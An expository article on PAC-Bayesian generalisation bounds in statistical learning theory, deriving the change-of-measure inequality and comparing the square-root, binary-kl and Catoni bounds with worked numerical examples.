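# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds and the supremum of a stochastic process

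## Why a learning guarantee needs a bound on a supremum

PAC-Bayesian bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a rule fitted to past data will perform on new data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's phrase for a guarantee that holds up to a small error and with a small chance of failure. "Bayesian" refers to two probability distributions over the candidate rules: a prior, which the analyst fixes before seeing the data, and a posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. Despite the name, the prior need not express anyone's belief and the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, traces the subject to work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson and to the first bounds of David McAllester, and mentions hundreds of papers since. Much recent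 interest comes from deep learning, where Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, rate the approach among the most promising tools for analysing neural networks.

The same technique is also used in probability problems outside learning, to bound how large the largest of many random quantities, such as the eigenvalues of a random matrix, is likely to be. Learning guarantees need the same kind of bound.

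### Risk and empirical risk

A supervised learning problem starts with n examples (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ), drawn independently from an unknown distribution P. Each Xᵢ is an object, such as a photograph, and Yᵢ is its label. A predictor f_θ is a function from objects to labels, and the parameter θ ranges over a set Θ. For a linear rule, θ is a vector of coefficients, and for a neural network of fixed architecture, it is the list of weights.

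A loss function ℓ(y′, y) ≥ 0 measures the cost of predicting y′ when the true label is y. In classification the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, equal to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and in regression it is the squared error (y′ − y)². The risk of a predictor is its average loss on a new example,

R(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(X), Y)],

and its empirical risk is its average loss on the examples in hand,

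r(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(Xᵢ), Yᵢ).

We can compute r(θ) but not R(θ), because P is unknown. The generalisation gap is R(θ) − r(θ), and a positive gap means that the predictor does worse on average on new examples than on the training examples. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on this gap that holds with high probability. The simplest learning method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the θ with the smallest r(θ) in the hope that R(θ) is small too.

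### Where the bound for one predictor breaks down

Suppose first that someone fixes θ before looking at the data. The losses of f_θ on the n examples are then independent random numbers with mean R(θ), so r(θ) is an ordinary sample average. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, gives

P( R(θ) > r(θ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) ) ≤ δ

for any failure probability δ. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the extra term is about 0.039. A fixed classifier that errs on 10% of the sample has a risk below about 14%, with 95% confidence.

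Now suppose we use the data to choose θ. If 1,000 people answer ten yes/no questions by tossing coins, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is about 62%. If we pick the top scorer and apply Hoeffding's inequality to that person's ten answers, we will conclude that the person knows something. The inequality holds for each person separately but fails for the top scorer, because we used the same ten answers both to pick that person and to estimate their skill.

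Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives an extreme example. The task is to predict from the ID of each of 2n students whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The candidate predictors are all 2²ⁿ possible tables from ID to "even" or "odd". After a random sample of n students, at least one table matches every observation, so the smallest empirical risk is zero. But at least half of the students are still unseen, and the selected table does no better than chance on them, so its expected risk is at least 1/4 however large n is.

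Hoeffding's inequality has its quantifiers in the wrong order for learning. It guarantees that for every θ there is an event of probability at least 1 − δ on which the gap is small, but a learner needs a single event of that probability on which the gap is small for every θ. The samples that produce a large gap differ from one predictor to another, and a search over predictors tends to find one with a large gap on the actual sample.

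A fresh test set avoids this problem, but it uses data that could have gone into training, and it works only once. If the analyst uses the test set to choose among several trained models, the choice again depends on the data, so Seldin treats validation as learning over a smaller set of candidates.

The general repair is almost trivial to state. Write θ̂ for the predictor that the analyst picks, by whatever method. Then

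R(θ̂) − r(θ̂) ≤ sup_θ [R(θ) − r(θ)],

where the supremum, sup, is the least upper bound over all θ in Θ; it is the maximum whenever a maximum exists. This inequality involves no probability. It holds for each data set and each method of choosing, so a high-probability bound on the right-hand side covers the left-hand side automatically. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, posed the problem in this form for classes of events: one sample has to serve for judging the probabilities of all the events at once.

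The supremum also settles whether empirical risk minimisation finds a nearly optimal predictor. If θ* has the smallest risk in Θ, then

R(θ̂) − R(θ*) = [R(θ̂) − r(θ̂)] + [r(θ̂) − r(θ*)] + [r(θ*) − R(θ*)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, since θ̂ minimises r. The last bracket involves only θ*, which does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds it. Only the first bracket, R(θ̂) − r(θ̂), requires a bound on the supremum.

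A guarantee based on the supremum can be pessimistic, because the supremum covers every predictor in Θ, including many that no sensible method would return. The guarantee also corrects only for selection, so it no longer holds if new examples come from a different distribution than the old ones. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter.

### Stochastic processes and two examples

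A stochastic process, or process, is a family of random variables Z(θ), one for each θ in some index set Θ. The index is time in everyday examples, but here it is a predictor, a parameter or a direction in space, and all the variables are functions of the same random data. In *Probability in High Dimension*, van Handel (2016) observes that in such problems the distribution of each Z(θ) is typically well understood, and the difficulty is the effect of the supremum.

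One example is the generalisation gap Z(θ) = R(θ) − r(θ) over a class of classifiers with the 0–1 loss. Its supremum is the worst-case gap over the class.

Another is the quadratic form Z(v) = v′Av, where A is a random symmetric d × d matrix, v is a vector of length 1 and v′ is its transpose. The index set is the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the supremum of v′Av over the sphere is the largest eigenvalue of A. The matrix to keep in mind is the error of an estimated covariance matrix. If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent copies of a random vector X with mean zero, and A is the sample covariance (1/n) Σᵢ XᵢXᵢ′ minus the true covariance E[XX′], then

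v′Av = (1/n) Σᵢ (v′Xᵢ)² − E[(v′X)²].

This is again a sample average minus its mean, now indexed by a direction v instead of a classifier. Its sign is opposite to that of the generalisation gap, which makes little difference to the methods.

### Exponential moments and tails

Bounds on a supremum start from bounds on the single variables, and these come from Markov's inequality: if Y ≥ 0 and a > 0, then P(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y]/a. Used directly it is weak. The exponential method, or Chernoff method, applies it to exp(λX) in place of X. For any λ > 0,

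P(X ≥ t) = P(exp(λX) ≥ exp(λt)) ≤ exp(−λt) E[exp(λX)].

The function λ ↦ E[exp(λX)] is the moment generating function of X. Since P(X ≥ t) does not depend on λ, one may choose the λ > 0 that minimises the bound exp(−λt) E[exp(λX)]. For a standard Gaussian variable, the moment generating function is exp(λ²/2), so the best choice for t > 0 is λ = t, which gives P(X ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/2).

This calculation requires only an upper bound on the moment generating function of X, so X need not be Gaussian. A variable X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ, and then P(X ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2σ²)). Dividing the definition by its right-hand side gives E[exp(λX − λ²σ²/2)] ≤ 1, the form that PAC-Bayesian proofs use. By Hoeffding's lemma, every variable confined to an interval [a, b] is sub-Gaussian after centring, with variance proxy (b − a)²/4. For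 an average of n independent losses in [0, 1], the moment generating functions multiply, the variance proxy falls to 1/(4n), and the tail bound becomes exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t recovers the term √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Squares behave worse. If X is standard Gaussian, E[exp(λX²)] equals 1/√(1 − 2λ) for λ < 1/2 and is infinite from λ = 1/2 onwards. So X² is not sub-Gaussian. It is sub-exponential, which means that P(|X²| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t/K) for some constant K, or equivalently (up to constants) that the moment generating function of the centred variable is under control for λ near zero only. The quadratic process v′Av is an average of such squares when the data are Gaussian. For averages of n independent, centred sub-exponential variables, Bernstein's inequality, as Vershynin (2016), in *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science*, proves it, gives a tail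 of the form

2 exp(−cn min(t²/K², t/K)),

with c a universal constant. Small deviations have a Gaussian tail, as the central limit theorem would lead one to expect, and large ones have the slower exponential tail of a single term.

If the tails are heavier still, as in the Pareto distribution, E[exp(λX)] is infinite for every λ > 0, so the exponential method gives no useful bound. This problem arises in least squares with heavy-tailed data.

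### The union bound

For a finite family the passage from single variables to the supremum takes one line. The maximum of Z₁, …, Z_N exceeds t exactly when at least one of them does, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(maxᵢ Zᵢ ≥ t) ≤ Σᵢ P(Zᵢ ≥ t).

This is the union bound. If each Zᵢ is a standard Gaussian variable, the right-hand side is at most N exp(−t²/2). Setting that equal to δ gives

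t = √(2(ln N + ln(1/δ))).

For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 this is √(2(ln 1000 + ln 20)), or about 4.45. The threshold for a single variable is √(2 ln 20), about 2.45, so a thousandfold increase in the number of variables less than doubles it. The logarithm comes from the exponential tail. If we knew only that each variable has variance 1, the bound P(Zᵢ ≥ t) ≤ 1/t² would give a threshold of √(N/δ), about 141.

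Adding probabilities loses very little when the variables are independent. The exact 95% point for the maximum of 1,000 independent standard Gaussians is about 3.88, and the union bound with exact Gaussian tail probabilities gives 3.89. The rest of the difference from 4.45 comes from using the estimate exp(−t²/2) for those probabilities. For sub-Gaussian variables, dependent or not, the mean of the maximum satisfies E[maxᵢ Zᵢ] ≤ σ√(2 ln N), which van Handel derives from the fact that the exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of independent standard Gaussians does grow like √(2 ln N).

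The union bound can be loose when the variables are dependent. If all 1,000 variables are copies of one another, the 95% point of their maximum is that of a single Gaussian, 1.64, but the union bound still gives 4.45.

Applied to N predictors with losses in [0, 1], the argument shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all of them simultaneously,

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √(ln(N/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 examples and 1,000 predictors, the extra term is 0.070, compared with 0.039 for one predictor. Alquier attributes the ln N term to having to learn which predictor is best. The bound is useful only while ln N is small compared with n. In the birthday example, ln N is 2n ln 2, so the extra term is at least √(ln 2), about 0.83. This is consistent with a true risk of 1/4 but too loose to be useful.

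The same method works for a quadratic form over finitely many directions. Vershynin uses it to prove the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. By this lemma, a random linear map into m dimensions preserves all distances among N points up to a relative error ε, with high probability, if m is at least a constant times ln N/ε². Bernstein's inequality bounds the error in one direction, and the pairs of points give at most N² directions.

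### A continuum of indices

Linear classifiers with real coefficients form an infinite family, and so do the unit vectors in two or more dimensions. The sum in the union bound then has infinitely many terms, ln N is infinite, and the bound is empty. Yet the largest eigenvalue of a d × d random matrix is a perfectly finite number. The reason is that neighbouring indices carry nearly the same variable. For unit vectors v and w,

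|v′Av − w′Aw| ≤ 2‖A‖ ‖v − w‖,

where ‖A‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of A and ‖v − w‖ the ordinary distance. The sphere holds infinitely many directions but, at any given resolution, only finitely many that differ appreciably, and the union bound counts every one of them at full cost.

One needs, then, some measure of the size of an index set other than the number of its elements. Two classical measures apply to classes of functions. The VC dimension of a class F of two-valued classifiers is the largest m for which some points x₁, …, x_m satisfy |{(f(x₁), …, f(x_m)) : f ∈ F}| = 2ᵐ, so that the members of F produce every possible labelling of those points. The Rademacher complexity of a class F, which Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, used to derive risk bounds, is

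Radₙ(F) = E[ sup_{f ∈ F} (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(Xᵢ) ],

where the εᵢ are independent random signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability; it measures how well the class can fit pure noise.

PAC-Bayesian bounds take a different approach, which starts from a small change to the union bound. Before seeing the data, the analyst can assign the predictors in a countable family weights π(θ) that sum to 1, and allow the bound for predictor θ to fail with probability π(θ)δ instead of dividing the failure probability δ equally. The failure probabilities still add up to δ, and the ln N term becomes ln(1/π(θ)), which is small for predictors with large weights. Seldin calls the result the Occam's razor bound. It covers countably infinite families but not a continuum, because a distribution with a density gives each single point weight zero, and ln(1/0) is infinite.

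The way out is to stop asking for a guarantee about a single point and ask for one about a distribution ρ spread over a region of the index set. The cost is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of ρ from π,

KL(ρ, π) = E_ρ[ln(dρ/dπ)],

the average under ρ of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ = π. It is infinite when ρ gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under π. It is also not symmetric in its two arguments. If ρ puts all its mass on one element θ of a countable set, KL(ρ, π) is exactly ln(1/π(θ)), the cost in the Occam's razor bound, and for uniform weights on N elements it is ln N.

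For two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ and means a and b,

KL(N(a, Σ), N(b, Σ)) = ½ (a − b)′Σ⁻¹(a − b).

In one dimension with variance σ², the logarithm of the ratio of the N(a, σ²) density to the N(b, σ²) density at x is [(x − b)² − (x − a)²]/(2σ²). Under N(a, σ²), the average of (x − b)² is σ² + (a − b)² and the average of (x − a)² is σ², so the average of the logarithm is (a − b)²/(2σ²).

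If the prior on d-dimensional space is N(0, σ²I), where I is the identity matrix, and the posterior is N(v, σ²I) for a unit vector v, the divergence is 1/(2σ²), which does not depend on v or d. With σ = 0.1 it is 50. As σ shrinks to zero, the posterior concentrates on v and the divergence grows without limit, just as the union bound does when it has to cover every point separately. For any positive σ the divergence is finite, and the change-of-measure inequality gives a bound that holds for all v at once.

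## The change-of-measure inequality and the PAC-Bayes theorem

Let π and ρ be probability distributions on the index set Θ, and let ρ be absolutely continuous with respect to π, which means that every set with probability zero under π also has probability zero under ρ. For a real function g on Θ, the change-of-measure inequality is

E_ρ[g] ≤ ln E_π[exp(g)] + KL(ρ, π).

The inequality involves no data. It is useful because ρ enters the right-hand side only through the divergence. The single number E_π[exp(g)] therefore bounds the average of g under every ρ at once, and the bound loosens as ρ moves away from π.

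### Proof and equality case

Write f for the density dρ/dπ. An average under ρ is an average under π with weight f, so E_ρ[exp(g)/f] equals the average of exp(g) under π over the region where f > 0, which is at most E_π[exp(g)]. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. Hence

ln E_π[exp(g)] ≥ ln E_ρ[exp(g − ln f)] ≥ E_ρ[g − ln f] = E_ρ[g] − KL(ρ, π),

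and moving the divergence to the other side gives the inequality.

Both steps become equalities when g − ln f is constant, in other words when f is proportional to exp(g). Since f must average to 1 under π, exactly one distribution has this property. Call it π_g. Its density is

dπ_g/dπ = exp(g) / E_π[exp(g)].

Physicists know it as a Gibbs distribution, the law of a system at a fixed temperature whose states have energies proportional to −g. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, states the exact size of the gap for every other ρ:

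ln E_π[exp(g)] = E_ρ[g] − KL(ρ, π) + KL(ρ, π_g).

The identity follows from averaging ln(dρ/dπ_g) = ln f − g + ln E_π[exp(g)] under ρ. Dropping the last term of the identity, which is never negative, gives the change-of-measure inequality.

A space with two points, a and b, shows all of this in numbers. Let π give each point probability 1/2, and let g(a) = 0 and g(b) = 2. Then E_π[exp(g)] = (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.195, whose logarithm is 1.434. No choice of ρ can push E_ρ[g] − KL(ρ, π) above that value:

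| ρ(a), ρ(b) | E_ρ[g] | KL(ρ, π) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 0.693 | 1.307 |
| 0.119, 0.881 | 1.762 | 0.328 | 1.434 |

The last row is π_g. Putting all the mass on b gives the largest average but a divergence of ln 2, while leaving ρ at π gives zero divergence but does not raise the average.

Since the bound is attained, the logarithm of the average exponential is itself a maximum:

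ln E_π[exp(g)] = max_ρ { E_ρ[g] − KL(ρ, π) }.

Conversely, KL(ρ, π) is the supremum over g of E_ρ[g] − ln E_π[exp(g)]. Each quantity therefore determines the other, a relation known in convex analysis as Legendre duality. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, trace the formula to Solomon Kullback, who stated it for finite sets in 1959, and its general form to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan and to Imre Csiszár in 1975. Many papers call it the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, prefer "change of measure inequality" because the Donsker–Varadhan formula takes a supremum over g, whereas a learning problem determines g and leaves ρ and π free.

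One more parameter is needed for the applications. Replacing g by λg for some λ > 0 and dividing by λ gives

E_ρ[g] ≤ (1/λ) ln E_π[exp(λg)] + KL(ρ, π)/λ.

Increasing λ reduces the weight on the divergence, but it also moves the first term towards the maximum of g. In the two-point example, where the maximum is 2, the first term is 1.434 at λ = 1 and 1.931 at λ = 10.

### From the inequality to the theorem

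Let Z(θ) be a process on Θ that depends on random data and satisfies the exponential-moment condition

E[exp(Z(θ))] ≤ 1 for each fixed θ,

where E without a subscript is the average over the data. The proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem takes four short steps from here.

Average the condition over the prior. Since every term is at most 1, so is the average: E_π[E[exp(Z(θ))]] ≤ 1.

Fubini's theorem lets us exchange the two averages for any non-negative function, provided that π is the same distribution for every data set. This gives E[W] ≤ 1, where W = E_π[exp(Z(θ))] is a single non-negative random variable.

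Apply Markov's inequality to W. It gives P(W ≥ 1/δ) ≤ δ.

Now fix any data set with W < 1/δ and apply the change-of-measure inequality with g(θ) = Z(θ). Since ln W < ln(1/δ), every ρ satisfies E_ρ[Z(θ)] ≤ KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ). Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[Z(θ)] ≤ KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ) for all distributions ρ simultaneously.

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all ρ simultaneously, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds separately for each fixed hypothesis and so does not cover one that a learner finds by searching the data. The argument uses probability only to bound the chance of the event W < 1/δ, whose definition does not involve ρ. As Seldin and colleagues emphasise, the last step is a deterministic relation, so one use of Markov's inequality covers every ρ, including one chosen after seeing the data.

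For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma supplies a suitable process, Z(θ) = λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) − λ²/(8n). Substituting it and dividing by λ gives the version that Alquier proves first and credits to an early preprint by Catoni. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ,

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r] + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The union bound is a special case. If the prior is uniform on N predictors and ρ is a point mass, the divergence is ln N, and setting λ = √(8n ln(N/δ)) gives the earlier extra term √(ln(N/δ)/(2n)).

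### What the premises exclude

The exchange of averages fails if π depends on the sample. In the birthday problem, some table from student ID to "even" or "odd" matches every observation. Suppose the analyst finds this table, θ̂, and then declares the prior to be a point mass on it. With ρ = π the divergence is zero. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the generalisation gap would then be below 0.012, but the gap is at least 1/4 on average. In the proof, W has become exp(Z(θ̂)), where Z(θ̂) is the value of the process at a point that the sample selected, and the mean of W need not be near 1. By Jensen's inequality, that mean is at least exp(n/8) when λ = n.

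The prior may, however, depend on the unknown distribution P, since P is the same for every sample. Catoni exploits this by taking a prior with density proportional to exp(−βR(θ)), which favours predictors of low true risk. Nobody can compute such a prior, but Catoni proves that a computable quantity bounds the divergence from it with high probability. The same reasoning identifies the ideal prior. If one replaces Markov's inequality by Jensen's, the theorem becomes a bound on the expected risk with E[KL(ρ, π)] as the cost, and

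E[KL(ρ, π)] = E[KL(ρ, E[ρ])] + KL(E[ρ], π),

where E[ρ] is the posterior averaged over all possible samples. The best prior is therefore E[ρ]. What remains of the cost is the mutual information between the sample and the parameter drawn from the posterior, a measure of how much the choice of θ reveals about the data. In practice analysts often approach this ideal by building the prior from a separate sample.

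The definition of Z(θ) also includes λ, so the analyst must fix λ in advance too. The best value for a given ρ is √(8n(KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ))), which depends on a divergence that is unknown until the data arrive. Suppose that n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and the divergence is 50. The best λ is then about 2,060, and the terms added to the empirical risk total 0.051. An analyst who had expected a divergence of 5 would have chosen λ ≈ 800, making the added terms 0.076, and one who had expected 500 would have chosen λ ≈ 6,340, making them 0.088.

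A grid removes most of this loss. Alquier applies the theorem to each λ in a finite set Λ with failure probability δ/|Λ|. This replaces ln(1/δ) by ln(|Λ|/δ) and lets the analyst choose the best member of Λ afterwards. There are ten powers of e between 1 and 10,000, so using them as the grid increases the logarithmic term by ln 10 ≈ 2.3. In the example, the best of them is e⁸ ≈ 2,981, and the added terms are 0.056, compared with 0.051 for the ideal λ. A geometric grid up to n has about ln n members, so the increase in the logarithmic term grows only like ln ln n.

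Choosing λ from the data without adjusting the bound is an easy mistake to make. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, report that two groups proved a bound for fixed λ with sub-Gaussian losses and then inserted the λ that minimised it for the observed data. One of the groups later corrected the argument. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund instead divide the possible values of the divergence into n intervals of length 1, use the best λ for each, and account for the number of intervals by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(en/δ). Divergences above n need no interval, because a bound with KL(ρ, π) > n does not improve with more data.

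The remaining premise is the exponential-moment condition, which the proof needs only on average over π. A few predictors can therefore have large exponential moments if the prior gives them little weight. But if E_π[E[exp(Z(θ))]] is infinite, Markov's inequality gives no useful bound. The proof uses the independence of the examples only to verify this condition.

### The square-root, binary-kl and Catoni forms

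Most well-known PAC-Bayesian bounds differ only in the choice of Z(θ). After Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's 1997 analysis of a Bayesian estimator, McAllester proved a bound for finite and countable families in 1998 and one for general index sets in 1999. The 1999 bound, for the 0–1 loss, is

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r] + √( (KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8) / (2n − 1) ).

It has no λ to choose. The price is the term (5/2) ln n + 8, which is 31 when n = 10,000.

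John Langford and Matthias Seeger, in 2001 and 2002, replaced the difference between the two risks by a divergence between them. For two numbers q and p between 0 and 1, let

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

the KL divergence between two coin tosses with success probabilities q and p. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, a note that later authors date to 2004, gave the result its usual constants. For n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, all ρ satisfy

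kl(E_ρ[r], E_ρ[R]) ≤ (KL(ρ, π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

This is the binary-kl form. To use it, compute the right-hand side and find the largest value of E_ρ[R] that is compatible with it.

Its proof follows the same four steps with Z(θ) = n kl(r(θ), R(θ)) − ln(2√n). The new work is the exponential-moment condition, E[exp(n kl(r(θ), R(θ)))] ≤ 2√n. Maurer first shows that, among losses in [0, 1] with a given mean, losses that take only the values 0 and 1 make this expectation largest. For those losses the expectation is a finite sum over the number of errors k, and the unknown risk cancels out of it, which leaves

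Σₖ C(n, k) (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. Stirling's approximation to the factorials then gives the bound 2√n. After the PAC-Bayes theorem, one more use of Jensen's inequality moves the averages over ρ inside kl, which is a convex function of its two arguments. Maurer also proves that the sum is at least √n, so this route cannot get rid of the logarithmic term. Whether another route could was a question that Maurer left open.

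The inequality kl(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)², due to Mark Pinsker, turns the binary-kl form into the square-root form

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r] + √( (KL(ρ, π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

Catoni avoids both the approximation and the logarithm of n by keeping λ. For independent 0–1 losses the moment generating function is known exactly: E[exp(−λ r(θ))] = (1 − cR(θ))ⁿ with c = 1 − exp(−λ/n). So the process Z(θ) = −λ r(θ) − n ln(1 − cR(θ)) satisfies E[exp(Z(θ))] = 1, with nothing lost. The theorem and Jensen's inequality then give

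E_ρ[R] ≤ [1 − exp(−(λE_ρ[r] + KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / [1 − exp(−λ/n)]

for each λ fixed in advance.

The differences are large when the empirical risk is small. Let n = 10,000, KL(ρ, π) = 50, E_ρ[r] = 0.02 and δ = 0.05. The square-root form bounds the risk by 0.02 + √(58.29/20,000) ≈ 0.074. In the binary-kl form the right-hand side is 0.00583, and the largest risk p with kl(0.02, p) ≤ 0.00583 is about 0.039. The table adds McAllester's original constants, Catoni's form with λ = n/2, and an explicit formula by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, E_ρ[r] + B + √(2E_ρ[r]B), where B is the right-hand side of the binary-kl form.

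| Bound | Upper limit on E_ρ[R] |
|---|---|
| McAllester, 1999 | 0.0848 |
| Square-root form | 0.0740 |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | 0.0411 |
| Binary-kl form | 0.0390 |
| Catoni's form, λ = n/2 | 0.0386 |

The square-root form adds 0.054 to the empirical risk and the binary-kl form adds 0.019. The square-root form adds more because Hoeffding's lemma and Pinsker's inequality allow for the worst-case variance of 0.25, which occurs at an error rate of one half, whereas the error indicator of a classifier that errs 2% of the time has variance 0.0196. With the same divergence and no training errors, the binary-kl form gives 0.0058 and the square-root form still gives 0.054. The binary-kl bound then shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

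Catoni's form is also insensitive to the choice of λ here. The best value, about 6,590, gives 0.0379, and λ = n gives 0.0395. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that the bound holds for all λ > 0 at once if ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2√n/δ), and that it is then equivalent to the binary-kl form. They prove this by applying the duality between KL and the log-average-exponential a second time, to the two coin tosses inside kl(q, p). We can therefore either fix λ or include an extra term of ln(2√n), which is 5.3 in the example.

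### The Gibbs posterior and the Bayesian posterior

A bound that holds for every ρ can also guide the choice of ρ. With λ fixed, the bound for losses in [0, 1] depends on ρ only through E_ρ[r] + KL(ρ, π)/λ. The equality case with g = −λr identifies the minimiser, a distribution known as the Gibbs posterior, with density

dρ/dπ = exp(−λ r(θ)) / E_π[exp(−λ r)].

Catoni's form has the same minimiser. For two predictors with empirical errors of 0.10 and 0.12, equal prior weights and λ = 100, the values of −λr are −10 and −12. These differ by 2, as in the two-point example, so the posterior weights are again 0.881 and 0.119. The weights approach the prior as λ falls towards zero, and concentrate on the predictor with the smallest empirical risk as λ grows.

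Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that a model with parameter θ assigns to the observed data. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of one example, then exp(−n r(θ)) is the likelihood, and the Gibbs posterior with λ = n is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. For other λ it is a fractional posterior, and for a loss such as the 0–1 loss it need not correspond to any probability model. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, see this as a practical advantage, since a Bayesian posterior under a wrong model can be inconsistent and can understate uncertainty.

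The guarantees also differ. A Bayesian statement about θ is conditional on the prior and the model being right, whereas the PAC-Bayes theorem is a frequentist statement about repeated sampling from P and holds for any prior. A poor prior only makes the divergence large and the bound loose. The distribution ρ does not have to be a Gibbs posterior. Alquier restricts ρ to Gaussian distributions, so choosing ρ becomes a minimisation over a mean and a variance.

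### What the theorem bounds

The left-hand side, E_ρ[R], is the average risk of a Gibbs predictor, a randomised rule that draws a fresh θ from ρ for each new object. It is the predictor's long-run error rate in classification.

Catoni and Alquier both prove a version of the bound for a single θ drawn from ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw together, the bound holds for R(θ) and r(θ) themselves, with ln((dρ/dπ)(θ)) in place of KL(ρ, π). The divergence is the average of that logarithm under ρ, so the logarithm for a particular draw can be larger or smaller than the divergence. The order of quantifiers is weaker here, because the analyst must choose the rule that turns data into ρ before applying the bound.

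Averaging the predictions is a third option. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is, the averaged predictor's risk is at most E_ρ[R] by Jensen's inequality. The 0–1 loss is not convex, but a majority vote weighted by ρ errs only on objects where predictors with at least half the total weight err. Its risk is therefore at most 2E_ρ[R] by Markov's inequality, or 0.078 in the example above.

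None of these is a bound for one particular predictor in a continuous family. A prior with a density gives the set {θ} probability zero, so a point mass on θ has infinite divergence from it. Changing the prior does not help much, since a probability distribution can give positive weight to at most countably many single points. The divergence climbs steadily as ρ narrows. For a prior N(0, σ²I) in d dimensions and a posterior N(m, s²I), it is

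KL(ρ, π) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)[s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1].

With d = 100 and s = σ/100, the second part alone is about 410. A bound for m itself must therefore use a distribution of some width around m and then account for the difference between m and the points around it.

### All sample sizes at once

The theorem requires n to be fixed in advance. It does not cover an analyst who recomputes the bound after every batch of data and stops when it looks good enough, because n then depends on the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that a union bound over sample sizes extends any PAC-Bayesian bound to this case. For example, size n can be given failure probability δ/(n(n + 1)), since these probabilities sum to δ over all n. At n = 10,000 this adds 18.4 to ln(1/δ), and the binary-kl bound in the example rises from 0.039 to a little over 0.042.

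Chugg and colleagues get the same protection for many bounds at no cost. They replace Markov's inequality by one that Jean Ville proved in 1939 for non-negative supermartingales, which are sequences of non-negative random variables whose expected next value, given the past, is never above the present one. If such a sequence starts with a mean of at most 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For losses in [0, 1], the sequence

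exp( λ Σ_{i≤t} (R(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ)) − tλ²/8 ), t = 1, 2, …,

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i, is a supermartingale for each fixed θ, because each new example multiplies it by a factor whose mean is at most 1. An average of supermartingales over a data-free prior is again a supermartingale. Ville's inequality therefore applies to the average, and the change-of-measure inequality covers all ρ at every time t. Replacing λ by λ/n, with n a sample size of special interest, Chugg and colleagues obtain

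E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r_t] + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ)) / (λt/n)

for all t and all ρ simultaneously, where r_t is the empirical risk on the first t examples. At t = n this is exactly the bound for a fixed sample size. For much larger t the term λ/(8n) does not shrink, so a bound that is to vanish needs a λ that decreases as the data accumulate, which their theorem also allows.

The binary-kl form does not fit this pattern. Chugg and colleagues handle it with a reverse-time version of Ville's inequality, which runs from large sample sizes to small ones. The resulting bound holds either for all t ≥ n with no loosening, or for all t with an extra constant factor and an added term of order ln ln t.

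Supermartingales also make independence unnecessary. Seldin and colleagues had already proved a binary-kl bound for dependent data, provided each loss has the same mean given everything before it. Their bound has ln((n + 1)/δ) where Maurer's has ln(2√n/δ). They had in mind learners whose actions determine which data they see next, as in reinforcement learning.

### Unbounded losses

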